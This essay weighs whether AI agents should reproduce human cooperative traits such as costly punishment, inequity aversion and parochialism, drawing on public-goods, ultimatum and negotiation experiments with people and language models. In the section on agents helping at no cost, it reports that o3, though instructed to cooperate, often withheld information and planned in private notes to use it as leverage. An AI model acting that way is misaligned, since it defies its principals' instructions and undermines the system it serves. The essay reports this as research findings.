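# Which features of human cooperation AI agents should reproduce: costly punishment, inequity aversion and parochialism

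## Human cooperative traits and the games that measure them

People cooperate with strangers on a scale that no other mammal matches, partly because of traits that lead them to make personal sacrifices. They pay to punish cheats, turn down money when a split looks unfair, favour members of their own group, and behave better when their reputation is at stake. Economists and psychologists have measured these traits for decades with simple games played for real money, and researchers now test AI agents with the same games. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses actions and deals with people or other agents. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

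Suppose an AI agent is bargaining for a second-hand bicycle. The bicycle is worth $70 to the buyer, and the seller would part with it for anything above $30, so a sale creates $40 of gain for the two of them to divide. The seller's agent names $68 and will not move. If the buyer's agent accepts, its principal gains $2 and the seller gains $38. If it walks away, neither gains anything. Plenty of people would walk away. An agent that cared only about its principal's money in this one deal would take the $2. Walking away loses $2 today, but a seller who expects refusals has a reason to open with a better price. So which of the human traits should the buyer's agent have, and would some disposition that no human has serve better? (A disposition here is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever produces it.)

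Bargaining of this kind already happens. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent and a $100 budget each, and the agents haggled over the employees' belongings for a week without human intervention. They struck 186 deals. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 in a run where the stronger of two models was the seller, and for $38 to the same buyer in a run where the weaker one was. Participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, so the people with the weaker agent mostly did not know they had done worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired nine language models as buyers and sellers of real products and found that some buyer agents offered more than the retail price, which a human shopper would probably have refused to pay.

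A principal may also want an agent unlike themselves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that delegating a negotiation to someone with different incentives can bring a strategic advantage. A buyer who would accept the $2 might benefit from sending an agent known for rejecting low offers. But telling the agent to be tough may not be enough. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

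### The social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if none do. Paying taxes and sharing a fishery are examples. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game, in which each contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version with convenient numbers. Four players get 20 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed, so it produces 1.6 tokens in all. A player's income is therefore

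income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of the group).

If players either give everything or give nothing, the possible outcomes are these:

| Number who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Everyone prefers a group of contributors, who earn 32 tokens each, to a group of free-riders, who earn 20 each. But any contributor in the table who alone switches to free-riding gains 12 tokens, going from 32 to 44 if everyone else contributes and from 8 to 20 if no one else does. The other three players lose 8 tokens each. A player who cares only about their own tokens and will not meet the others again therefore contributes nothing.

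Real players fall in between. Mean contributions in such experiments are usually between 40% and 60% of what players hold, according to *Action Being Character*, a paper on the predictions of game theory. The range across places is wider. When Herrmann and colleagues ran ten rounds of the game with undergraduates in 16 cities, the mean contribution ranged from 4.9 tokens in the least cooperative pool to 11.5 in the most cooperative. Contributions typically fall over repeated rounds, often to nearly complete free-riding by the end.

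One likely reason for the decline is that many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate to the extent that others do, or that they expect others to. A few free-riders then lead the rest to give less. Experimenters can measure conditional cooperation by asking each player how much they would give if the others gave 0 on average, then 1, then 2, and so on. The more steeply a player's answers rise, the more conditional their cooperation. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, used the slope of these answers as its measure.

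### The other games

The **prisoner's dilemma** is the two-player relative of the public goods game. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, and the payoffs run in the order T > R > P > S: the temptation of defecting on a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, and yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. (Most versions add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other.)

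In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, divides a sum with another, who has no say. The dictator has no strategic reason to give, such as fear of a refusal, so the amount given is a rough measure of willingness to share.

In the **ultimatum game**, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. The buyer's agent in the bicycle example faces roughly the responder's choice, with $2 out of $40 on offer.

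The **third-party punishment game** adds a bystander to the dictator game. The bystander receives half as much money as the dictator has to divide, and can spend some of it to reduce the dictator's earnings, often by three units for each unit spent. The bystander has lost nothing to the dictator and gets nothing back for punishing.

The **minimal-group allocation task** measures whether people favour their own group when membership means almost nothing. The experimenter sorts people by a trivial criterion, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and each person then divides money between anonymous members of the two groups, keeping none of it. Because the groups have no history of conflict and the person dividing the money gains nothing, any favouritism must come from the grouping itself.

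All of these games record choices, and a choice is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. A player who rejects a low offer may dislike inequality, be angry with the proposer, or be following a rule about how to respond to low offers.

### Four costly traits

Costly punishment means paying to reduce another player's payoff in response to what they did. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that players punished free-riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought them no material benefit. They punished free-riders more the further they fell below the group's standard. *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher) reports that almost two-thirds of third parties also paid to punish an unfair division. Punishment does not necessarily make a group richer, since both the punisher and the punished lose money.

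Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. Economists call it disadvantageous when one has less than the other person and advantageous when one has more. Its best-known sign is that people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. In *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) report that over 70% of American adults outside universities rejected an offer of 10% of the stake. In Fijian villages, 85% of people accepted the same offer. Henrich and Henrich ran the games on Yasawa Island in Fiji and report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most villagers accepted even an offer of zero.

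The Fijians cared about fairness. In interviews afterwards they said, as the Americans did, that the proposer ought to give half, and their own offers were relatively high. But they did not think it proper for one person to reject or punish on their own initiative. Asking an AI agent to treat a lopsided offer "as a human would" therefore doesn't specify what it should do, because the American and Fijian responses are both human. The difference also seems to extend beyond Fiji. In a comparison of 33 communities from 15 small-scale societies, people in larger communities were much more willing to pay to punish unfair offers than people in smaller ones.

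Parochialism means cooperating more with members of one's own group than with outsiders, with or without hostility to the outsiders. In the classic study, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971), subjects favoured their own group when handing out real rewards and penalties, although neither self-interest nor earlier hostility gave them a reason to. They did so even when it reduced the two groups' combined total, according to FORRT's teaching summary, *Minimal Group Effect*. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* reads the literature as suggesting that warmth towards one's own group drives the effect more than ill will towards the other. The pattern also appears outside the countries where psychologists usually work. Among the 1,783 people in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, the odds of a generous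 choice were nearly five times as high when the recipient belonged to the chooser's own group.

The remaining trait is cooperation that depends on reputation. Theorists call this pattern indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and receive help because of their own. In one model, players first decide whether to contribute to a public good and later meet in pairs, where one may need the other's help. A player can refuse to help a known free-rider without harming their own reputation. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that laboratory experiments support this model, but that how strongly it applies depends on how well people can track reputations and verify them.

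### How the traits could have evolved

Somebody who gives something up to help others starts at a disadvantage against somebody who doesn't, so a trait that makes people help needs a compensating benefit to survive. In general, help must reach other helpers more often than it would by chance. Cooperation can last when β × *b* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper gives up, *b* is what the recipient gains, and β is how strongly help is skewed toward other helpers. The main explanations of cooperation differ on what makes β large enough.

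Kinship can sustain cooperation because a gene for helping relatives tends to benefit copies of itself. Here β is the coefficient of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings, so selection favors helping a sibling when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Direct reciprocity, where people help those who have helped them, can sustain cooperation between unrelated pairs. Neither explains cooperation in large groups well, because relatedness falls quickly as groups grow and reciprocity tends to collapse once many people are involved.

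Reputation and punishment can support cooperation more widely. People with a bad reputation lose help even from strangers, and free-riders in a group with enough punishers lose more than they gained by not contributing. But punishment creates what theorists call the second-order free-rider problem, in which people who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers. One proposed solution is that punishing marks a person as a trustworthy partner. Another is that punishers first signal their intentions and act only if enough others will join them.

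Mathematical models show that reputation and punishment can sustain any behaviour as costly as cooperation, whether or not it benefits anybody. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that a family in one Fijian community fell into bad standing after breaking the local norm against working on Sundays. While the family was away, thieves took their cooking pots and crops, and somebody set fire to one of their fields. The neighbours did not pursue the culprits, as they would have if the family had been in good standing. The same system keeps people contributing to village feasts and building their houses to face the prescribed way.

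Something else must therefore explain why useful norms are so common, and competition between groups is the leading candidate. Even without war, groups whose norms make them prosperous can attract migrants, raise more children, survive droughts that wipe out their neighbours, or be imitated. The condition is now *R* × *b* > *c*, with *R* = *F*/(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share of variation that lies between groups instead of within them. Based on interviews with 759 people from four Kenyan ethnic groups, *F* for cultural norms is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A cooperative norm can then spread if its benefit is more than about nine times its cost (at 0.1) or four times (at 0.2). For genes, *F* among African populations is about 0.002, so the benefit would have to be about 500 times the cost. If this account is right, competition between groups acts mostly on culture, which is consistent with the large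 differences between American and Fijian players.

Norms and behaviours that spread by these routes are not necessarily good for everyone they affect. Powerful members of a society can promote norms that serve themselves, and norms that harm a group's own members can persist. Henrich and Muthukrishna list foot-binding and female genital cutting among the practices that social sanctions have sustained. Cooperation can also come at other people's expense. They describe nepotism and cronyism as cooperation among relatives and friends that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. The Turkana, one of the four Kenyan groups, think it wrong to raid another Turkana, however distant, but not wrong to raid the surrounding peoples. This norm could well help the Turkana prosper, but the neighbours who lose their cattle would still have good reason to object.

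## What it means for an AI agent to copy a human trait

An AI agent could copy the behaviour, the motive or the function of a human trait without copying the other two. Suppose a buyer refuses a deal on a bicycle that would leave them $2 better off. The behaviour is the refusal. The motive is whatever drives it, perhaps anger at the seller or a dislike of gaining so much less than the seller. The function is the effect that explains why the trait has lasted, which here is probably that people who refuse bad offers get better ones later.

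Biologists similarly distinguish the psychological mechanism behind an act from the reason that mechanism evolved. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* points out that Robert Trivers, whose theory explains why helping those who help back benefits the helper, never assumed that people calculate this benefit. He thought that moral anger at cheats might motivate them instead. *When Punishment Pays* applies the same distinction to punishment. Natural selection gave people emotions that benefit them on average, so they punish even in an anonymous, one-off experiment where they gain nothing by it. The average benefit explains why people are inclined to punish, but it doesn't justify each act of punishment.

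The motive for a behaviour and its function can also differ more than they seem to. The paper *Punishment* suggests that people often punish out of concern for fairness or status, and that deterring cheats may be a by-product of a behaviour that mainly kept the punisher from falling behind. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* uses a battery of games to tell such motives apart.

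Someone building the buyer's agent would need a different design to copy the behaviour, the motive or the function. Copying the behaviour might take one rule, such as refusing any deal that gives the buyer less than a fifth of the gain, and the agent would apply that rule whether it was buying a bicycle or a kidney. Copying the motive would mean making the agent averse to unequal outcomes in general, which would also affect choices that nobody had considered. The builder could copy only the function by giving the agent a published minimum that it can't lower. That might get better opening offers without making the agent dislike inequality.

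A disposition must also be stable to serve its function. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), reframing a task or suggesting a different role to an agent can dramatically change how current models behave. Even if a buyer's agent often refused low offers in the laboratory, a seller who can talk it out of refusing has little reason to open with a better price.

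### Stand-ins, representatives and participants

Some AI agents stand in for human subjects in research. An economist might use them to estimate how people would respond to a new tax. These agents should reproduce human traits accurately, including undesirable ones, so they should punish innocent people as often as humans do. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models for this purpose because the usual training makes models too agreeable and too similar to one another.

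Other agents represent a principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products already on sale, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices. A Pine AI customer wants a lower bill, whether or not the agent argues as a person would. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) likewise judged nine models in 9,840 supply-contract negotiations by whether the agents served their principals' economic interests, using a game-theoretic solution as the benchmark instead of human play. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

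Their experiment also gives a reason to want an agent that differs from its principal. In bargaining, the side that loses less by waiting usually gets more. A firm can't easily change how much it loses from delay, but it can tell its agent to bargain as though it would lose little. The patience levels written into the prompts, which both sides knew, accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the gains were split.

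Agency law has long judged representatives by how they carry out their duties, not by whether they resemble the people they represent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on five of these duties: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. To succeed, an agent must reach an agreement within its mandate whenever one is available. So if a buyer sets a limit of $70 and says nothing else, an agent that rejects a final price of $68 because it considers the price unfair has failed. If the buyer shares the agent's view of fairness, the agent's reason for refusing should be that the buyer wants it to.

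The remaining use is as an independent participant, an agent that belongs to a group without acting for any one member. It might maintain shared software or schedule work for a team. Such an agent is judged by how well things go for the group and for anyone the group affects. Human-like reactions could help if people find them easier to predict or trust, but being more human would not in itself make the agent better.

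### How closely trained models match people

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the term "behavioural alignment" for the similarity between models and people. Their definition covers the factors that influence behaviour and the way behaviour changes over time, so a matching average is not enough. One of their tests used a trust game, in which a player with $10 sends some of it to a second player, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second player may send some back. In the comparison game, the second player can't return anything. People sent $6.0 on average when a return was possible and $3.6 when it wasn't, while GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3. Xie and colleagues count this as alignment because people and GPT-4 both sent more when a return was possible, but the difference was four times as large for people.

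Alignment in this sense is separate from alignment in safety research, which concerns whether a model complies with human preferences and values. A model that matched people perfectly would also cheat as often as they do. The two goals seem to conflict in practice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an "aligned" version that its developer had trained further, typically towards answers that human raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues gave both models the rules of a game and its history up to a point where a real person had made a choice, then recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. They compared the two models by how well these probabilities correlated with what people had done.

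The main test covered 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The comparisons below exclude pairs that predicted too poorly or put too little probability on the permitted answers. Two further tests are at the bottom.

| Human decisions predicted | Base model better | Aligned model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing a sum by alternating offers | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to believe a seller, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
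| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, over 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal in the last two rows also appears inside the longer games. In the first round of the alternating-offers game, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, they lost 82 to 4. The difference seems to depend on whether the players have a history. People who have one retaliate, bluff and return favours, while people facing a single choice stay closer to the textbook answer. Base models still won five to one when both models read identical plain text, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to be selfish or emotional didn't help much.

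Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by what the further training does to unpopular answers. In a standard version of that training, the ideal result gives each answer *x* a probability proportional to

π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability, *r*(*x*) is the score that stands for the raters' approval, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to where it started. Suppose a base model gives retaliation a probability of 30% and forgiveness 70%, and raters' approval puts forgiveness ahead by 2β. Forgiveness gains a factor of e², about 7.4, and retaliation falls to roughly 5%. If people in fact retaliate 30% of the time, training towards what they approve of has moved the model away from what they do.

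This evidence is about prediction, and a model could predict revenge accurately without taking it. The human players were also facing language models, although most didn't know it, and all the models tested had openly downloadable weights. Training for raters' approval is probably not the whole explanation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models with transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. The match was also worse after training for reasoning or vision, neither of which is mainly about pleasing raters. The average effects were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations), but among instruction-following models of the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

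Further training does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human choices from experiments, and it matched people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. *SimBench* (2025) reports that instruction training improves predictions on questions where most people agree but worsens them on questions where people are divided. It seems that ordinary assistants lose the variety in human responses because their training does not reward keeping it.

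*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI models were mostly fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the game-theoretic solution, though models from different developers differ a good deal. A developer who wants an agent with human traits will therefore probably have to restore some of them deliberately.

Comparing averages is not enough to check whether agents have copied a human trait. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine models repeat a large human experiment in which each player plays a form of the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours at once. In the best-matching model's groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, most of the agents cooperated at close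 to the average rate, while the human group included committed cooperators and habitual defectors. The standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 for the agents and 0.17 for people.

The agents also followed different rules from people. People cooperate more when more of their neighbours have just cooperated. On the grid, agents that had defected in the previous round cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group more varied in most of the settings, but didn't correct this difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked this model out of nine because its average came closest to that of people, so the match between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks. A simulation that fitted the original data well could still wrongly predict the effect of, say, removing a few defectors.

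Models can also fail to adjust to a change of partners as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small models with people, who cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5% when partners changed every round and could no longer return the favour. One model cooperated every time in both conditions, and two cooperated more with changing partners. These models are far from the current frontier, but the comparison shows that an agent can copy cooperative behaviour without copying its function.

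### The argument for copying

For a stand-in, the case for copying human traits is simply that people have them. For representatives and participants it takes an argument, and the usual one, that a trait sustains cooperation among people and so AI agents should have it too, needs four premises:

1. The trait benefits people, once its costs are counted.
2. AI agents face the problem that the trait solves.
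3. They have no cheaper means of solving it.
4. They can have the trait without the harms it does among people.

The argument that AI agents should copy costly punishment would need four premises: groups with punishers end up better off even after counting the losses from punishment; AI agents, like people, are tempted to free-ride; contracts or supervision would not stop them with smaller losses; and agents built to punish free-riders would not also start feuds. Someone can accept any three of these and still reasonably reject the conclusion.

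Premise 1 does not specify who must benefit from the trait. When an agent punishes, its principal pays the cost while the whole group gains, so each principal has a reason to want everyone else's agents to punish and their own to abstain. This recreates the second-order free-rider problem among the principals. A trait can therefore satisfy premise 1 for a group but not for the person whose money the agent is spending.

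AI agents differ most obviously from people on the third premise, since people can't publish their intentions in a form that others can check. *CoopEval* (2026) tests six models in four social dilemmas with four families of mechanisms that change the game itself, including mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them. If one of these mechanisms works, developers don't need to build agents that bear grudges.

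### Deferring to evolution, and the debunking reply

A supporter of copying might object that this takes apart something nobody fully understands. People have lived with these traits for a very long time, and a trait that looks wasteful may have a benefit no one has noticed. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give a careful version of this argument in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which discusses human enhancement. They argue that anyone who proposes to improve on a human trait should first explain why evolution hasn't already done so.

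Bostrom and Sandberg allow three kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed, as with a craving for sugar, which made sense when food was scarce. Evolution's standard may differ from ours, as with contraception, which fails by the standard of reproduction but gives many people what they want. Or we may have tools that evolution lacked. For AI agents, these answers correspond closely to doubts about premises 2, 1 and 3, respectively. There is also less need for caution with AI agents, because Bostrom and Sandberg were worried about tampering with a working organism. A language model has no evolved balance of traits to upset, and importing one human trait without the rest of human psychology is itself a kind of tampering.

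The debunking reply goes further and treats a trait's origins as a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you took the pill, your belief could still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it. Similarly, if natural selection would have made people feel that cheats deserve to suffer whether or not they do, the feeling is no evidence that they do. Dale and Saad note that philosophers have made such arguments against values concerning retribution and the preference for our own species, which one philosopher traces to tribal tendencies.

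Arguments from a trait's evolutionary origin don't affect its measured benefits. If punishment makes groups richer, it does so wherever the urge to punish came from. The arguments challenge those who would build retribution or group loyalty into an agent because it feels right. Even then they are contested, and one familiar objection is that they would also count against kindness, which has an evolutionary history too. Dale and Saad themselves warn that an AI system trained to discard tribal attitudes might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. A trait's origin alone therefore can't show whether it is worth copying.

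Learning values by imitation also has a practical difficulty. An AI system that imitates people who handle debunking arguments badly will not learn to handle them well. If it is to imitate people who handle them well, someone has to decide who those people are, and the experts disagree. Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, as long as people can correct them later. They reason that a change could make a safe system dangerous if it is unsound, but would not make a dangerous system safe even if it is sound. A developer can take the debunking of retribution seriously when choosing what to train without building an agent that revises its own values in response to every clever argument.

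### Whether AI agents face the same problem

The human traits evolved or spread in a world where people have to give something up to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents would help each other when helping required no sacrifice. Ten copies of one model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A group that played perfectly would finish about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

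Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of that, o3-mini 50%, and o3, the more capable relative of o3-mini, 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could evidently do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private notes are consistent with this result, since 39% of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for.

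The result for o3-mini is less clear, because unwillingness to help can't fully explain it. The model answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the requests came automatically. Something about the automated version may have changed its behaviour. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Premise 2 fails in this setting because agents gained nothing by withholding, so they had no reason to free-ride. If anything, o3 resembled a person who won't do a favour without getting one back, which is sensible among strangers but was useless here. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, and fines might have worked too. But a three-step instruction to request what you need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to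 about 157, more than the bonus did for that model. The instruction was also cheaper than costly punishment, which would have used up some of the revenue that the agents were supposed to maximise.

The premise is much more plausible when agents answer to different principals. Two firms' agents drawing on the same fishery have a real conflict. Telling both agents to maximise the total catch over the years would not resolve it, because each firm can gain by instructing its own agent differently.

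## Costly punishment: when it leaves a group better off

If one firm's agent overfishes the shared fishery, the other firm's agent needs some way to respond. People often respond by punishing the offender, even at a cost to themselves. Premise 1 of the argument for copying holds for costly punishment only if groups that punish are better off after subtracting that cost. This is easy to calculate in the public goods game where each player gets 20 tokens.

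If three of the four players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing everything, and the others earn 24 each. Many experiments add a punishment stage in which each token a player spends removes 3 from the target. At that rate, cancelling the free-rider's gain of 12 takes 4 tokens. The punishers lose those 4 and the free-rider loses 12, so the punishment destroys 16 tokens.

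Punishment may lead the free-rider to contribute. The group earns 116 tokens a round with one free-rider and 128 when everybody contributes, so each round of compliance adds 12. Two rounds of compliance more than make up for the 16 tokens lost to the punishment. If the punishment comes in the last round, or the free-rider ignores it, the group recovers none of those tokens.

A punisher recovers the cost of punishment sooner than the group does. If a free-rider starts contributing, each of the other players gets 8 more tokens a round, so a punisher who spent all 4 punishment tokens alone is ahead after one round. The group needs two rounds because its total includes the free-rider's losses. The other two contributors also gain 8 tokens each without paying for the punishment, which is the second-order free-rider problem.

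Conditional cooperation can make punishment much more beneficial to the group. If one free-rider would have led everybody else to stop contributing, punishment prevents a fall from 128 tokens to 80. That saves 48 tokens in a single round, three times the 16 that the punishment destroys. Retaliation reduces the benefit. If the free-rider hits back with 4 punishment tokens, the exchange destroys 32 tokens, and the group needs three rounds of compliance to recover them. If the two of them keep retaliating at a rate of one 4-token strike a round, the feud destroys 16 tokens each round while compliance adds only 12, so the group never recovers its losses, even if everybody contributes in full.

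### Short games and long games

In the 1999 experiment that showed how heavily players punish free-riders, Fehr and Gächter had 112 people play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The tokens and returns were the same as in the running example, but punishment worked differently. Each point cut the target's income by 10%, and points became more expensive as a player assigned more of them. Some players stayed in the same group of four throughout, and others changed groups every round.

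| Mean contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Earnings took longer to improve. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment began to earn more in the fourth round and were earning about 20% more by the tenth, while changing groups took nine rounds to show any gain. Part of the late gain came from falling earnings in the groups without punishment, where contributions were collapsing.

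The delay makes sense given how people responded. In fixed groups, players whom others had punished for giving less than everything raised their contribution 89% of the time, but only by 4.6 tokens on average. An increase of that size adds about 2.8 tokens to the group's earnings, so a punishment that destroyed 16 tokens would take six rounds to pay for itself. (The real delay was probably shorter, since small shortfalls drew small punishments.)

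In a later experiment, reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter again found that punishment raised contributions. But in *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues list this experiment among several in which average payoffs fell, and they knew of only one in which punishment had raised average payoffs.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that the earlier games had been too short. Yong (2008) reports in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* that they put 207 people into fixed groups of three for either ten rounds or fifty. Each contributed token paid half a token to every member, and, as usual, a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. Over ten rounds, players in groups with punishment contributed 3.6 tokens more than those in groups without it but earned 4.7 less. Over fifty rounds, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more.

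In this game, each extra token contributed adds half a token to average earnings, so these figures imply that the ten-round groups gained 1.8 tokens from cooperating and lost about 6.5 to punishment. The fifty-round groups gained 4.8 and lost only about 1.8. People who knew they would be together for a long time gave more and punished less even in their first ten rounds. The threat of punishment seems to have sustained their cooperation more than punishment itself did. Average earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, which suggests that the threat worked only while more rounds remained.

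### Punishment between two players

Punishment looked less beneficial in a study by Dreber and colleagues, in which 104 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another. Some players could choose to punish instead of cooperating or defecting, which cost them 1 unit and their partner 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another, where cooperating did the partner more good, but it didn't significantly change average payoffs in either.

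The players who punished most tended to earn least, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished. When a partner defected, successful players usually defected in return and cooperated again later, while unsuccessful ones paid to punish, which sometimes led the partner to punish back.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that punishment is of no use in this design. With only two players, someone can already hurt the offender, and only the offender, by no longer cooperating. In a larger group, withholding a contribution hurts everyone, including those who contributed, so punishment aimed at one person is more useful. This is a good objection, and it limits the finding to pairs. Pairs still matter, though, because many AI representatives deal with one counterpart at a time. A purchasing agent cheated by a supplier can buy less from it, and paying extra to hurt the supplier would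 probably add little.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) ran the two-player game with strong and weak players to test whether punishment had failed only because the players were equals. Defectors were still most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

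### Revenge and the punishment of contributors

In the successful groups of the fifty-round game, each player could punish only once a round, and the target couldn't tell who had done it. Groups outside a laboratory often lack this protection against retaliation. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested what happens without it. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played the running example's game, at the same price for punishment, in fixed groups over 30 rounds. A third of the groups could not punish, and a third could punish once a round, anonymously. In the remaining groups, players saw who had punished whom and could keep punishing back until nobody wanted to continue or could afford to.

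The table gives tokens per player per round in the second half of the game. The two middle rows can be calculated from the contributions and the number of punishment tokens, each of which destroys 4 tokens.

| Rounds 16–30 | No punishment | Anonymous punishment | Open punishment with revenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Earnings before punishment | 22.7 | 28.9 | 27.5 |
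| Destroyed by punishment | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Final earnings | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

Groups that could take revenge kept most of the extra contributions but lost about two-thirds of the extra earnings. Two of the ten groups fell into long feuds, which explain most of the difference. Players also punished free-riders less, perhaps because they expected retaliation. With only ten groups of each kind, the remaining gain of 1.7 tokens is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two forms of punishment. The experiment therefore shows that a few feuding groups can offset much of what the others gain, but it doesn't establish that revenge cancels the benefit of punishment.

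Revenge probably also explains much of what economists call antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Herrmann and colleagues found it in all 16 of the cities where they ran the running example's game, with 1,120 students in total. In some cities players punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free-riders. The effect of allowing punishment differed accordingly:

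| Mean contribution (of 20 tokens) | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In Boston, which had the least antisocial punishment, the extra contributions were worth 5.2 tokens per player per round. Groups would be better off if players each spent less than about 1.3 tokens per round on punishing. In Athens there were no extra contributions, so everything players spent on punishment was a loss. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

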